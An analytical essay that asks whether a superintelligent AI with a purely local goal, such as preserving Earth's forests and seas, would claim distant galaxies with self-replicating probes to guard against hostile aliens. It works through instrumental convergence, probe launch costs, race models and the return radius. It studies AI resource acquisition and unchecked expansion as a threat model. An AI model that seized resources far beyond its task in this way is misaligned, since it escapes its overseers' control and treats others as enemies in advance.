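# Defensive cosmic expansion: would an AI with local goals claim distant space to guard against aliens?

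## What is the claim, and what background does it need?

Defensive expansion means claiming distant resources to protect what one already has, rather than for the sake of the resources themselves. Some writers on advanced AI think it could happen on a cosmic scale. For example, an AI far more capable than any person might have the single goal of keeping Earth's forests and seas in a particular condition. Other galaxies hold nothing that this goal requires. The AI might still send probes to claim their raw material before anyone else does, because something hostile could one day set out from one of them.

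This argument matters because one hope in AI safety is that an AI with modest goals would have modest effects. If the argument is sound, an AI that cares only about one planet might still expand beyond it.

The argument needs six premises, and each invites a question that could sink it.

1. Rivals may exist. Somewhere close enough to matter there is, or will be, another civilization or its machines. How likely is that, when nobody has found one?
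2. They may expand. A civilization that stays at home threatens nobody far away. If some do spread, as the "grabby aliens" model supposes, when would they get here?
3. Their arrival would harm the local goal. Would strangers with that much power wreck the Earth or take it over, or would they have reasons to bargain?
4. Holding distant resources lowers that harm. Does more territory make the home planet safer, or does it add border to defend and make the owner easier to spot?
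5. Expansion costs less than it saves. How far, how fast and how cheaply can probes travel, could they turn on their owner, and how much should a small chance of a distant threat weigh against spending now?
6. No cheaper protection is as good. Would hiding, deterrence, trade or a first strike (the policy people associate with the "dark forest" picture of space) do the job for less?

Whether defensive expansion is worthwhile depends on four quantities. Let p be the probability that a hostile expander would otherwise reach the Earth, and L the loss to the AI's goal if one does. Let r be the share of that expected loss that holding distant space removes, and C the loss to the goal from expanding, in the same units as L. Expansion is worthwhile when p × L × r is greater than C, and it is the best policy only if its surplus is larger than that of every alternative. A tiny p doesn't rule out expansion,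 because C may be even smaller. But if holding distant territory does nothing to protect the Earth, r is zero and no threat justifies expanding, however grave. If expansion provokes an attack that would not otherwise have come, r is negative.

### Final goals and instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps achieve a final goal, which is what the agent ultimately wants. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such goals to refuelling, which almost all drivers sometimes have to do, wherever they are going. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that many intelligent agents will probably try to stay in existence, keep their goals intact, improve their technology and acquire resources, because doing so raises the chance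 of achieving a very wide range of final goals. In the opening case, the distant galaxies are only a means to the final goal, which is the forests and seas.

Local final goals are easily confused with bounded ones. A local goal depends only on what happens in a limited region, such as one planet. A bounded goal can be fully or almost fully satisfied with a finite amount of resources. Bostrom's example of an apparently very limited goal, to make 32 paperclips, is bounded but not local, since the paperclips could be anywhere. Keeping the Earth habitable for as many years as possible is local but not bounded, because imported fuel could always add a few more years.

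The distinction matters because an AI with open-ended goals hardly needs the threat of aliens as a reason to expand. According to the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI whose preferences can never be fully satisfied would get more from a whole universe than from a share of one. Such an AI would take galaxies to use them. Defensive expansion is therefore interesting mainly for AIs whose goals don't give them this motive. Bostrom has argued that even an AI that cares only about one planet would want resources from beyond it, though he gives reasons besides security.

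A singleton is a single decision-making agent with no serious rival on its own world. Discussions of defensive expansion usually assume one, since an AI still struggling for control of the Earth faces more immediate threats than aliens. But a singleton may still have rivals elsewhere in the universe. Bostrom describes a singleton spreading in all directions through space that he assumes to be empty, though he acknowledges that uncertainty about other superintelligences complicates the picture in ways "that we do not currently fully comprehend". The six premises are an attempt to fill this gap.

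### Probes and distances

A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe (after the mathematician John von Neumann), is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination. Bostrom reckons that the owner would pay to build and launch only one working probe, rather than a new spacecraft for every star, because the copies would use asteroids for material and starlight for energy. Nobody has built one. The engineer Alex Ellery, in *Self replicating probes in SETI*, argues that they are feasible and describes 3D-printed electric motors as a step towards them.

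How far would they have to go? Light takes 499 seconds to travel from the Sun to the Earth, according to *Our Place in a Vast Universe* (2008). If that distance is scaled down to one centimetre, the other distances are as follows.

| | Real distance | On the shrunken map |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest star | 4.2 light years | 2.7 km |
| Width of the Milky Way | about 100,000 light years | 63,000 km, or one and a half times round the Earth |
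| Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy | 2.5 million light years | 1.6 million km, or four times as far as the Moon |
| Limit of reach | 16.5 billion light years | 10 billion km, or more than twice as far as Neptune |

At a fifth of the speed of light, a craft would take about twenty years to reach the nearest star and more than twelve million to reach Andromeda.

The last row marks the edge of the reachable universe, the region that a craft launched now could ever reach. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, even light leaving now can never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years, measured to where the galaxies are today. Slower craft can't get that far. Telescopes can see regions that are now up to 46.4 billion light years away, because the light they catch set out when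 everything was closer together. The reachable region has about 4.5% of the volume of the observable one (the cube of 16.5/46.4), which matches Ord's statement that less than 5% of the galaxies now observable could ever be affected from here. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond the reachable limit.

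Ord also notes that the boundary is symmetrical. If nothing that leaves the Earth today can reach a galaxy, nothing that leaves that galaxy today can reach the Earth. Aliens beyond the boundary are a threat only if they set out earlier, when they had more time to cross. This assumes that the expansion of space keeps accelerating, which is the standard model, but Ord warns that it is not settled.

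Light lag, the delay caused by the finite speed of light, makes a large territory hard to run from the centre. An AI on Earth would learn of an attack on an outpost in Andromeda 2.5 million years late, and its orders would take as long again to arrive, so distant outposts would have to respond to intruders on standing orders. Between more distant places, the expansion of the universe eventually ends communication altogether. In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, the physicist S. Jay Olson (2022) calculated how many messages home and a new settlement could exchange before that happens, if each side waits for the other's message before replying. The number is roughly 2,770 for NGC 300, a galaxy about 6 million light years away, and around 70 for the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, at 230 million light years. The farthest settlements could never send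 a message home.

### The Fermi question and the Hart-Tipler argument

If probes can do all this, other civilizations have had a long time to send some. Over lunch at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked, "Where is everybody?", and his companions understood him to mean extraterrestrials. Eric Jones (1985) collected letters from the three surviving companions in *Where Is Everybody?* One of them, Herbert York, remembered Fermi calculating that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. York also recalled Fermi suggesting that they had not come because interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or because civilizations might not last long enough.

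*The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (Gray 2016) argues that Fermi was doubting interstellar travel, not the existence of aliens. The evidence is weaker than Gray suggests. The passage he quotes from York begins after the line about visits being overdue, and York told Jones that he was "much hazier" about the remarks Gray relies on.

Gray is more clearly right that Michael Hart made the argument now named after Fermi, in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975). Hart began from what he called Fact A: there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He then imagined humans sending ships at a tenth of the speed of light to the hundred nearest stars, with each colony later sending out ships of its own. Without pauses between voyages, the frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. With pauses as long as the voyages, it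 would take about twice that. Even allowing two million years, this is only one part in 5,000 of the Galaxy's age, which Hart took to be about ten billion years. Lack of time could therefore explain the absence only if every other civilization had started within the last two million years. Hart also doubted that lack of interest could explain it, because that would have to hold for every species in every period of its history. He concluded that humans are probably the first civilization in the Galaxy.

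Hart imagined human-like colonists travelling between the stars. In 1980 Frank Tipler replaced them with self-replicating machines. In a passage Gray quotes, he wrote that these could explore or colonize the Galaxy in less than 300 million years using present-day rockets, which is 3% of Hart's age for the Galaxy. *Eternity in six hours*, by Armstrong and Sandberg, contends that a civilization already spread among the stars could launch probes to the whole reachable universe fairly easily, so the silence of other galaxies needs explaining too. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson pictured humanity's descendants spreading at close to the speed of light and "easily overpowering any less developed life in the way". Aliens expanding like this with Earth in their way would pose the threat in the second and third premises.

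The Hart-Tipler argument falls short of a proof because, as Gray points out, it assumes that interstellar travel is feasible, that colonization would be fast and would include the Earth, and that the colonies would last. In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019) tested some of these assumptions in a model with moving stars, scarce habitable worlds and settlements that eventually die out. They confirmed that settlers could readily fill the Milky Way in less than its age, but they also found conditions under which a planet like the Earth could go unvisited in an inhabited galaxy. They also cite a calculation that compares radio searches so far to checking a small pool's worth of water from the ocean, which is too little to rule out alien signals.

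As of December 2026, nobody has detected an alien civilization. In October, BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *I’m very optimistic there's life out there* (2026) reported that there was still no sign of any life beyond the Earth. In June, astronomers found no signals from alien technology on the third known visitor from another star system (Mogensen 2026, *Search for alien technology on interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty*). *A Brief-ish History of SETI. Part IX* (Williams 2026) reviews possible alien signals, including some for which nobody could rule out an extraterrestrial source, but an unexplained signal doesn't count as a detection.

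The apparent absence of aliens makes it harder to hold both that an AI could expand through space and that aliens threaten it. If self-replicating probes are reliable and need few resources, the AI can send them, but so could anyone else, and the apparent absence of alien machines in the Solar System suggests that nobody nearby has. If such probes are impractical, many civilizations could exist, but they could not arrive in force and the AI could not contain them. The argument is strongest if travel is easy and rivals have not had time to get here, so the threat is more likely to come from other galaxies than from neighbouring stars.

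## Why would an AI that cares about one place want distant resources?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in a small volume of space, such as its home planet. He argues that it would still have two reasons to collect resources from everywhere else. It could use them to build computers that work out better ways of using the planet's resources, and to build ever stronger defences around the planet.

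These reasons would matter little if distant resources took a lot of effort to collect, because each further improvement in the plan for the forests or in their protection would eventually be tiny. Bostrom argues that self-replicating probes would let the AI collect the resources with very little effort, so even tiny gains would justify it. He thinks the AI might keep adding safeguards indefinitely, and argues in a footnote that discounting the future wouldn't by itself stop it.

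Suppose that the chance of losing the planet starts at 1 in 100 and that every doubling of the defences halves it. The first doubling removes half a percentage point of risk. The tenth removes only a thousandth of a point and takes more than 500 times as much material. A government would stop long before then, because it also has schools and hospitals to pay for. The AI has no other use for the material. It cares about the planet's forests and seas, and dismantling a distant asteroid doesn't harm them. So C, the cost of expansion to the AI's goal, could be close to zero even for a gigantic project.

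Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put this kind of reasoning into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions and add up the value that the agent places on the final state of each one:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

An agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term is constant. For the forest AI, every term except the Earth's is constant. The paper defines a "cheap lunch" as a plan for one region that borrows only resources the agent would have left idle, returns all of them, and at some point yields new ones. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to build and later return it. The proof shows that adding a cheap lunch in a region the agent is indifferent to never makes the agent worse off. Adding one makes the agent better off only if its best plan at home needs the extra resources.

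The model leaves out everything specific to defence. One region can affect another only through the agent's own stock of resources, so a hostile fleet can't travel between them. Extra resources are also "never detrimental" by assumption, which excludes the possibility that claiming a galaxy provokes its neighbours. (Thorstad has more general doubts about such theorems, as the title of Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* suggests.)

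Bostrom's 32-paperclip AI also wants more resources, but it uses them to check its work, whereas the planet-loving AI uses them to improve or protect something. After making the paperclips, the paperclip AI can't be certain that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification. It could use extra resources to inspect them, correct any fault and inspect them again. Each round adds less confidence than the last, but the AI carries on as long as no other action would serve its goal better. It would soon stop if it counted 99.9% confidence as good enough, but the planet-loving AI couldn't stop so easily, since a planet that is safe this century might not be safe in the next.

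### Does Bostrom's argument depend on aliens?

Neither of these cases depends on aliens. Bostrom doesn't say whom the planet's defences are meant to keep out, and he assumes that the space his AI colonizes is empty. But he does mention that an AI that starts late may find that competitors have already secured everything within reach.

Bostrom's draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) argues that very powerful civilizations or other beings probably exist somewhere, though not necessarily in the observable universe, and that they may have norms that newcomers would be prudent to respect. Those norms might let a newcomer use only some of the resources it controls for its own purposes. If he is right, the existence of such beings could be a reason for an AI to hold back.

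Without aliens, Bostrom's two reasons are weaker than they look when the goal concerns a single planet. Most of the remaining dangers are natural. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a civilization could spread across the Galaxy to avoid losing everything to a nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst. But a second settlement wouldn't protect the particular forests an AI cares about. The AI would need to shield them where they are, and it could probably build the shields from material in the Solar System.

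In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) describe how a civilization could get far more computation without leaving home. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit is proportional to the temperature, and the universe is cooling, so a civilization that waits could eventually do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing with the same energy. A mass the size of the Earth, converted to energy in that colder era, would power more computation than the whole observable universe could today. The full gain is more than a trillion years away, which is too late to help an AI manage living forests, but an AI whose goal can be delayed could stay home and wait. In a footnote, Sandberg and colleagues suggest that civilizations with bounded goals might often do this, but they then call the strategy risky because expansive civilizations may be around.

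### The version with aliens

In *The Fermi paradox, Bayes’ rule, and existential risk management*, Miller and Felton (2017) treat that risk as a reason to expand. They argue that even a peaceful species with no desire to leave its home system should recognise that evolution could easily produce an imperialistic or xenocidal species elsewhere. If the peaceful species leaves its neighbourhood unsettled, others may take the resources there and eventually overcome it, so colonizing the neighbourhood "might be a prudent means of self-defense" (quoted in Naudé, *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They add that at least a few aliens would probably want to interfere with other species, perhaps to help them or to spread a religion. Well-meaning visitors who wanted to improve the Earth's climate could be as bad for the forest AI as conquerors.

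Miller and Felton have living species in mind, but their reasoning would apply equally to an AI because it requires only that the party staying home has something to lose.

Armstrong and Sandberg had already described what happens if everyone reasons like this. Several civilizations might all be willing to leave the universe uncolonized, but each worries that others could seize galaxies and use them against it, and expects the rest to have the same worry. One side's reasonable precaution then looks like an aggressive attack to the others. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that nobody has a good reason to hold back, since claiming the universe first always minimizes the risk and takes very few resources.

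"Always" is too strong, because a civilization that develops a million years after its neighbours can't be first, and trying to catch up might draw the attention of someone who would otherwise have ignored it. Acting on the argument also creates some of the danger it is meant to reduce, because anyone who does so becomes a threat to everyone else. Naudé applies the same argument to aliens, suggesting that an alien superintelligence may have a strong incentive to colonize the Earth before humans can expand into space.

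In *Silence in the sky*, a 2013 article from the University of Oxford, Armstrong says that "pre-emption is perhaps the best reason for expansion". He was talking about pre-empting a civilization's own breakaway groups rather than aliens. These groups might leave because they were oppressed or ideologically committed to expansion, and a central power that wanted to stop them would do best to reach the other galaxies first. Sandberg then gave the example that is relevant to a singleton, an alien species that wants to turn the universe into parking lots. He said others might expand to prevent this even if they had no interest in owning the universe.

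### Four defensive uses of distant space

If the AI decides to guard against aliens, distant space could give it material for defences at home, a buffer that attackers would have to cross, or early warning of an attack. Claiming that space could also keep its resources from rivals.

Importing material is the least promising of these. Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, argues that moving meaningful quantities between stars would take more resources than producing the same things at home by mining, recycling and substitution. Even a perfect rocket, with exhaust leaving at the speed of light, would use up much of its load as fuel. Sandberg and colleagues use a formula in which the fraction left after reaching speed v is exp(−artanh(v/c)), where c is the speed of light. That is 58% at half the speed of light and 7% at 99% of it, before the rocket uses any fuel to slow down. They calculate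 that a civilization could still multiply the mass of its home supercluster about 2,700 times by importing matter, if it could use every kind, including dark matter. But the operation would be visible from very far away, which is a drawback for an AI worried about being noticed. Sandberg and colleagues also think that a civilization capable of expanding could maintain huge stockpiles of defensive equipment at home.

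Lane mentions Russia as a precedent for defensive depth, since its colonized borderlands forced invaders to fight their way through. He doubts that this would work in space, because a stealthy invader with superior technology might pass between settled planets undetected. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model of expansion, probes fly more or less directly to the target galaxy instead of hopping from star to star to gather fuel. An attacker that did the same could bypass every outpost. Depth protects the home planet only if the outposts can find and catch ships crossing the gaps between them.

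Early warning takes fewer resources, since the outposts need only watch and report. If an outpost d light years away sees an attacker pass at speed v, its message, travelling at the speed of light c, reaches home d × (c/v − 1) years before the attacker. An outpost 100 light years away would give 900 years' notice of an attacker travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, 100 years at half the speed of light and only one year at 99% of it. To get a century's notice of the fastest of these attackers, the AI would need outposts almost 10,000 light years away. Lane estimates that a civilization near the galactic centre could distribute probes throughout the Galaxy's disc in about five million years, even at an average of 1% of the speed of light.

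Denial means occupying a place so nobody else can use it. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine "police probes" that sit unobtrusively in other galaxies and prevent unauthorized activity, although their owner has no use for those galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues suggest something similar for a civilization that plans to sleep until the universe is colder. It would leave behind automatic guards, which might stop anyone from launching self-replicating probes for large-scale colonization. Denial fits the local goal best of the four, because the AI benefits without bringing anything home. But the AI would also be treating every newcomer as an enemy in advance, including those who would never have come near the Earth.

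### Would it all come too late?

Space travel is slow, and a superintelligence could think very fast. At a fifth of the speed of light, a round trip to fetch material from the nearest star would take about 40 years, and one to Andromeda about 25 million. By then the AI might have done nearly everything it could for its planet with local resources. This is a serious objection to importing computers or raw material for any purpose that can't wait.

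It has less force against defence, which only has to be ready before the attacker arrives. Denial doesn't depend on deliveries at all, because a guard begins work as soon as it reaches its post. But it can't stop an attacker that left before it got there. If probes travel at speed v and attackers at speed w, a guard at distance d can prevent an attack on the Earth only if

d/v + d/w ≤ T

where T is the length of time the AI cares about. The first term is the guard's journey out, and the second is the journey of an attacker that would otherwise have left just after the guard arrived.

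Even if T is unlimited, the expansion of the universe limits d. The guard's journey out and the attacker's journey back can together cover at most the 16.5 billion light years that light leaving now can travel, or about 8.2 billion each. This is the return radius, the distance within which a settled galaxy can still send anything home, and the calculation of imports by Sandberg and colleagues has the same limit. Nothing the AI does beyond it can affect the Earth, so a strictly local goal gives it no reason to claim anything farther away, whatever aliens do there. The sphere inside the return radius has only an eighth of the volume of the reachable universe, but it still contains hundreds of millions of galaxies.

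### Three kinds of goal

The AI's goal determines how many of these uses remain. The table compares three AIs. The first wants the Earth's forests and seas to last as long as possible, the second wants to make 32 paperclips on Earth, and the third wants the forests and seas to stay as they are for the next thousand years and doesn't care what happens afterwards. The distances in the last column assume that probes and attackers both travel at a fifth of the speed of light.

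| | Forests and seas for as long as possible | 32 paperclips | Forests and seas for 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Useful if home supplies run short | Home supplies are ample | Only from within 100 light years |
| Depth | Useful if outposts can catch attackers | Useful until the job is done | Only within 100 light years |
| Early warning | Useful, and better from farther away | Useful until the job is done | Only from within 100 light years |
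| Denial | Useful as far as the return radius | Useful until the job is done | Only within 100 light years |

The first AI has the strongest reason to expand. It can wait for distant projects to produce benefits, and it always has something left to lose. Over such long periods, even a rare kind of attacker has many chances to appear.

The paperclip AI, by contrast, has little to defend once it has made its 32 paperclips. Aliens could melt them, but they couldn't make it false that the AI once made them. At most, an attacker could take away the chance to do more checking, which by then is worth almost nothing. This assumes the goal is only to make the paperclips. If the goal is for 32 paperclips to go on existing, the AI has to guard them forever, and it has much the same reasons to expand as the first AI. Even a modest goal can therefore lead to defensive expansion if the result has to last.

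With a thousand-year deadline, the AI has no defensive reason to go beyond its own part of the Galaxy. Even if probes and attackers travelled at almost the speed of light, a guard more than 500 light years away would be useless to it, and the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years wide. The region within 500 light years still contains a great many stars. Because the deadline applies only to the AI's goal, self-replicating probes could also keep spreading after it passed unless the AI had designed them to stop, and its goal would give it no reason to do so.

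## How far, how fast and how cheaply could it expand?

Guarding distant space makes sense for the AI only if it can get there without using up what it wants to protect. The most detailed estimate of what the journey would take is *Eternity in six hours*, in which Armstrong and Sandberg work out how to send a probe to every galaxy within reach. They want to show that known physics allows this, though they don't expect anyone to follow their plan exactly. So where present engineering falls short, they assume that a future civilization could copy anything nature does and automate any task.

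### Six hours of sunlight

The scheme begins with a replicator, the part that lands and builds copies of itself. Armstrong and Sandberg give it a mass of 30 grams, including its AI. An acorn, which they describe as a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for making more acorns, can weigh even less, at one gram. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a much more cautious design that Robert Freitas published in 1980.

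A launcher at home can send the replicator towards a galaxy, but the replicator needs a rocket and fuel to stop when it arrives. Fuel makes up nearly all of the probe's mass. With a nuclear fission rocket, braking a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light takes a 35-tonne probe. With an antimatter rocket, the probe would be only 5 kg even at 99% of the speed of light. On the longest journeys, the expansion of space would do much of the braking, so a 1 kg probe might not need a main rocket.

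The energy to launch the probes comes from the Sun. Machines on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to mine the planet and throw material into orbit. They turn half of that material into solar collectors, which beam more power back to the mine. If each round takes five years, growth is exponential and the machines use up Mercury in 31 years. The collectors form a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate structures around the Sun. Coilguns (long rows of electromagnets) or lasers launch the probes. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the swarm turns a third of the sunlight into useful power and that the launchers transfer half of that power to the probes.

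The last two columns of the table show how long the whole swarm would have to run to launch probes at every galaxy in range.

| Braking rocket | Probe mass | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in range | Time with a 30 g replicator | Time with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
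| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

On arrival, each probe would build a swarm around a local star and fire slower probes at the other stars in its galaxy. Two or three generations of machines would be enough to reach every star in range.

The 31 years for taking Mercury apart look too short. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material off the planet, and most of the lifting happens in the last four years. If half of the total energy ended up as heat in the planet, the surface would have to reach about 11,000 degrees to radiate it away, roughly twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. They mention cooling the core as a concern. But the launch doesn't need the whole planet. With a thousandth of the swarm, it would take 250 days instead of six hours,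 a negligible delay compared with a journey of millions of years.

Dust is a more serious weakness, as Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. They estimate that about one probe in 31 would survive the longest trips, and their plan sends 40 to each galaxy. For any one of the farthest galaxies, this leaves about a one-in-four chance that no probe arrives. A civilization collecting galaxies could accept missing some, but an AI trying to keep rivals out would be leaving those galaxies unguarded. It could cut the chance of missing each one to one in a million by sending about 420 antimatter probes to every galaxy, which would take a day of the swarm's output instead of 2.3 hours.

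Sending more probes can't make up for much more dust, because the chance of survival falls exponentially as dangerous grains increase. With ten times as many grains, the longest trips would need about 700 trillion probes per galaxy. The slower probes seem safer because Armstrong and Sandberg send only two of each, but this assumes that a coasting probe can pack itself into a cross-section of one square centimetre. 35 tonnes of uranium would have to form a rod about 18 km long. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018), a later report on settling the universe quickly, gives a better answer, which is that heavier probes can survive larger impacts. Dust inside the Milky Way is a separate problem that may rule out launching directly from the Sun, in which case the AI would first have to build staging posts some thousands of light years outside the Galaxy.

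Writers on interstellar travel still disagree about whether launch energy is a serious obstacle. *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (2026) treats energy as the main barrier and a substantial burden even for an advanced civilization, and it investigates whether pulsars, the spinning remnants of dead stars, could launch the probes instead. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) estimates that a 10 kg probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need around 10¹⁵ joules, which it considers negligible. The answer depends on the civilization's available power. Humanity uses about 12 trillion watts, according to Ord. At that rate, supplying the energy for the 10 kg probe would take a few minutes, and supplying it for one of the 15-tonne fusion probes would take more than two years. A complete Dyson swarm could supply the energy for one of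 the fusion probes in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

So the launch takes few resources for anyone who already has a swarm and a working replicator. It is much less clear how hard those would be to develop. Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* argues that people rarely work out how difficult technologies such as Dyson spheres would be to build, and it suggests self-replicating probes as a case to study. The replicator wouldn't need to be especially light, since the last column of the table shows that the launch time stays short by cosmic standards even if the replicator is almost 17 million times heavier. But whatever its mass, it would be useless if it couldn't copy itself reliably after a million years in space.

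### Buying speed

In *Space races*, Sandberg asks how fast a civilization could go if it could turn matter into energy without loss. Suppose that it makes a fraction f of its matter into probes and burns the rest to launch them. If the total mass is R, the energy available is (1 − f)Rc². Accelerating the probes takes (γ − 1)fRc², where γ is the ratio of a moving object's energy to its energy at rest. Setting the two equal gives γ = 1/f, and therefore

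v = c√(1 − f²)

To launch probes at half the speed of light, the civilization burns only 13% of its matter and makes the other 87% into probes. At 80% of the speed of light it burns 40%, and at 99% it burns 86%. These figures cover only the launch. To stop from 87% of the speed of light, a probe with a perfect rocket must start with 3.7 times the mass of its payload, and one with the fusion rocket Sandberg considers must start with about 64,000 times its payload's mass.

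If two groups set out from the same place at the same time, the richer one wins because it can send probes of the same mass to the same destinations and use its extra energy to make them faster. The poorer group might get to a few targets first by concentrating on them, but the richer group can do the same if it anticipates this. Secrecy therefore helps the poorer group. Limits on speed also help it, because once dust or heat stops both sides from going any faster, the success of each launch depends on chance. Sandberg assumes that whoever claims a place keeps it, partly because an owner could destroy the resources before an invader took them.

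This result is useful to an AI that fears breakaway groups from its own world. It applies much less to aliens, who start from somewhere else at a different time. Near the speed of light, even enormous resources add almost no speed. Over 100 million light years, light would arrive only about a million years before a probe travelling at 99% of its speed. If aliens launched such a probe two million years before the AI launched its own, and the target was equally far from both, the aliens would arrive first, whatever resources the AI had.

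A civilization can also collect wealth along the way. In Sandberg's example, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a destination 200 light years away at 83% of the speed of light, and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group can reach only 55% of the speed of light and would need 361 years if it went straight there. But if it first spreads to nearby stars, gathers their resources and then uses everything for a dash, it can arrive after 214 years, including the time spent gathering. Less than seven years of gathering isn't enough for it to arrive first, and more than 40 is too long, since even light needs 200 years for the trip.

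The example works only if the poorer group can use new resources as soon as it reaches them. Sandberg says a long delay could defeat the strategy, and a footnote recalls an estimate of about 40 years for putting resources to use. A delay that long would eliminate the whole advantage. The model also spreads stars evenly through space so that gathering can begin at once, but the nearest star to the Sun is more than seven years away at 55% of the speed of light. Over two million light years these problems almost disappear, because the direct route takes about 2.4 million years and leaves some 400,000 years to spare. Gathering resources first is therefore sensible for reaching other galaxies but doubtful for winning a race to a nearby star. The richer group could also copy the strategy, and Sandberg calls its failure to do so a major mistake.

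### Racing the aliens

The best distance to aim for depends on how common rivals are. Nearby space contains few resources, because volume grows with the cube of distance, but rivals will already have claimed much of distant space. Sandberg argues that a civilization trying to claim as much as possible should concentrate on distances of around λ^(−1/3), where λ measures how often other civilizations appear.

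His definition of λ doesn't fit this formula. He defines it as a rate per volume of spacetime, such as new civilizations per cubic light year per year. He says this is similar to the model in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), and the later *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) gives the units of such a rate as appearances per cubic billion light years per billion years. The inverse cube root of this kind of rate isn't a distance, because its value would change if time were counted in centuries instead of years. For a rate, the matching distance is (c/λ)^(1/4), roughly the size of a region in which one civilization appears in the time light takes to cross it.

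The cube root makes sense if λ is the number of civilizations per unit volume. If there is one for every cube 300 million light years on a side, the average distance to the nearest is about 0.55 times that length, or 166 million light years. If both sides started now and spread equally fast, their frontiers would meet after about 83 million light years, so an AI planning to go 300 million light years would usually meet another civilization first. Sandberg gives only an order of magnitude, but the difference between 83 and 300 million light years matters to an AI that wants a defensible border.

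Nobody knows λ, and Sandberg also considers a civilization that doesn't know even its order of magnitude. Such a civilization would do best to divide its effort equally among tenfold ranges of distance, putting as much into targets one to ten million light years away as into those ten to a hundred million light years away, and so on out to the limit of its reach.

If rivals are rare enough, they will probably all be too far away to meet. Sandberg prints the condition for this as λ < (4π/3)/d³, where d is the farthest distance anyone can reach. The constant appears to be upside down. A sphere of radius d has a volume of (4π/3)d³, so the expected number of rivals inside it is (4π/3)d³λ, and this is less than one only if

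λ < 3/(4πd³)

At the printed threshold, the expected number of rival civilizations within reach would be about 17.5. If civilizations were scattered at random, the chance of having no rival within reach would be about one in 40 million, so an AI that relied on the printed formula would consider itself safe when it almost certainly had rivals within reach. If d is 16.5 billion light years, the value Ord gives, the corrected threshold is one civilization per 19,000 cubes, each a billion light years on a side.

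Even below the corrected threshold, the AI could still have a rival. When the expected number of rivals is one, the chance of at least one is 63%, and at a tenth of that density it is nearly 10%. The size of the sphere also depends on what the AI wants to protect. A civilization setting out now can threaten the Earth only if it starts inside the sphere, but Ord points out that it could contest galaxies within our reach from twice as far away. An AI that cares only about the Earth's forests and seas can ignore the larger sphere, which has eight times the volume.

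### Does competition burn what it settles?

These calculations assume that someone controls the resources used for expansion. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) describes what might happen if nobody does. He imagines colonists who land at a star, grow, and launch "seeds" towards other stars. They have varied values and act independently, and nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars. After enough generations, only the fastest colonists are at the frontier, because the others have fallen behind.

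Such colonists would turn almost everything they could grow quickly into more seeds. At a stable frontier, an average of only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Resources that are slow to exploit would remain, but few colonists would stay behind to use them, and those who did would be in a hurry to catch up.

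Expansion of this kind would be a poor defence. The AI needs guards who stay in place, but Hanson's colonists would move on and leave the interior almost empty. An intruder who got past the frontier would then meet little resistance. For the AI, this is a worse problem than the waste, since it never wanted the burned material for itself.

Armstrong and Sandberg reply that Hanson's model depends on short hops and many generations. In their own scheme, at most two steps separate the home civilization from its farthest colonies, which leaves little time for selection to favour reckless colonists. Sandberg adds that a civilization can expand fast without using up much of what it settles. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, it could get a hundred million times as much launch energy by harvesting a region only 464 times as wide. He allows that rivals already at the speed limit might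 waste huge amounts on extra probes, in the hope that one gets lucky.

A singleton whose copies all keep its goal has no reason to behave like Hanson's colonists. It could set a budget, send its guards directly to their posts and tell them to stay there. Colonist-like behavior becomes a danger again if the copies' goals change, or if several groups leave home and none can restrain the others. Armstrong and Sandberg's low estimate of the resources needed therefore applies to a unified civilization, and a divided one could use far more resources for less protection.

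### How much of this reach is any use at home?

An AI with a local goal has no reason to go beyond the return radius, even to keep rivals out. Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, including many faint ones that Armstrong and Sandberg leave out, and that only about 2 billion of them are within the return radius.

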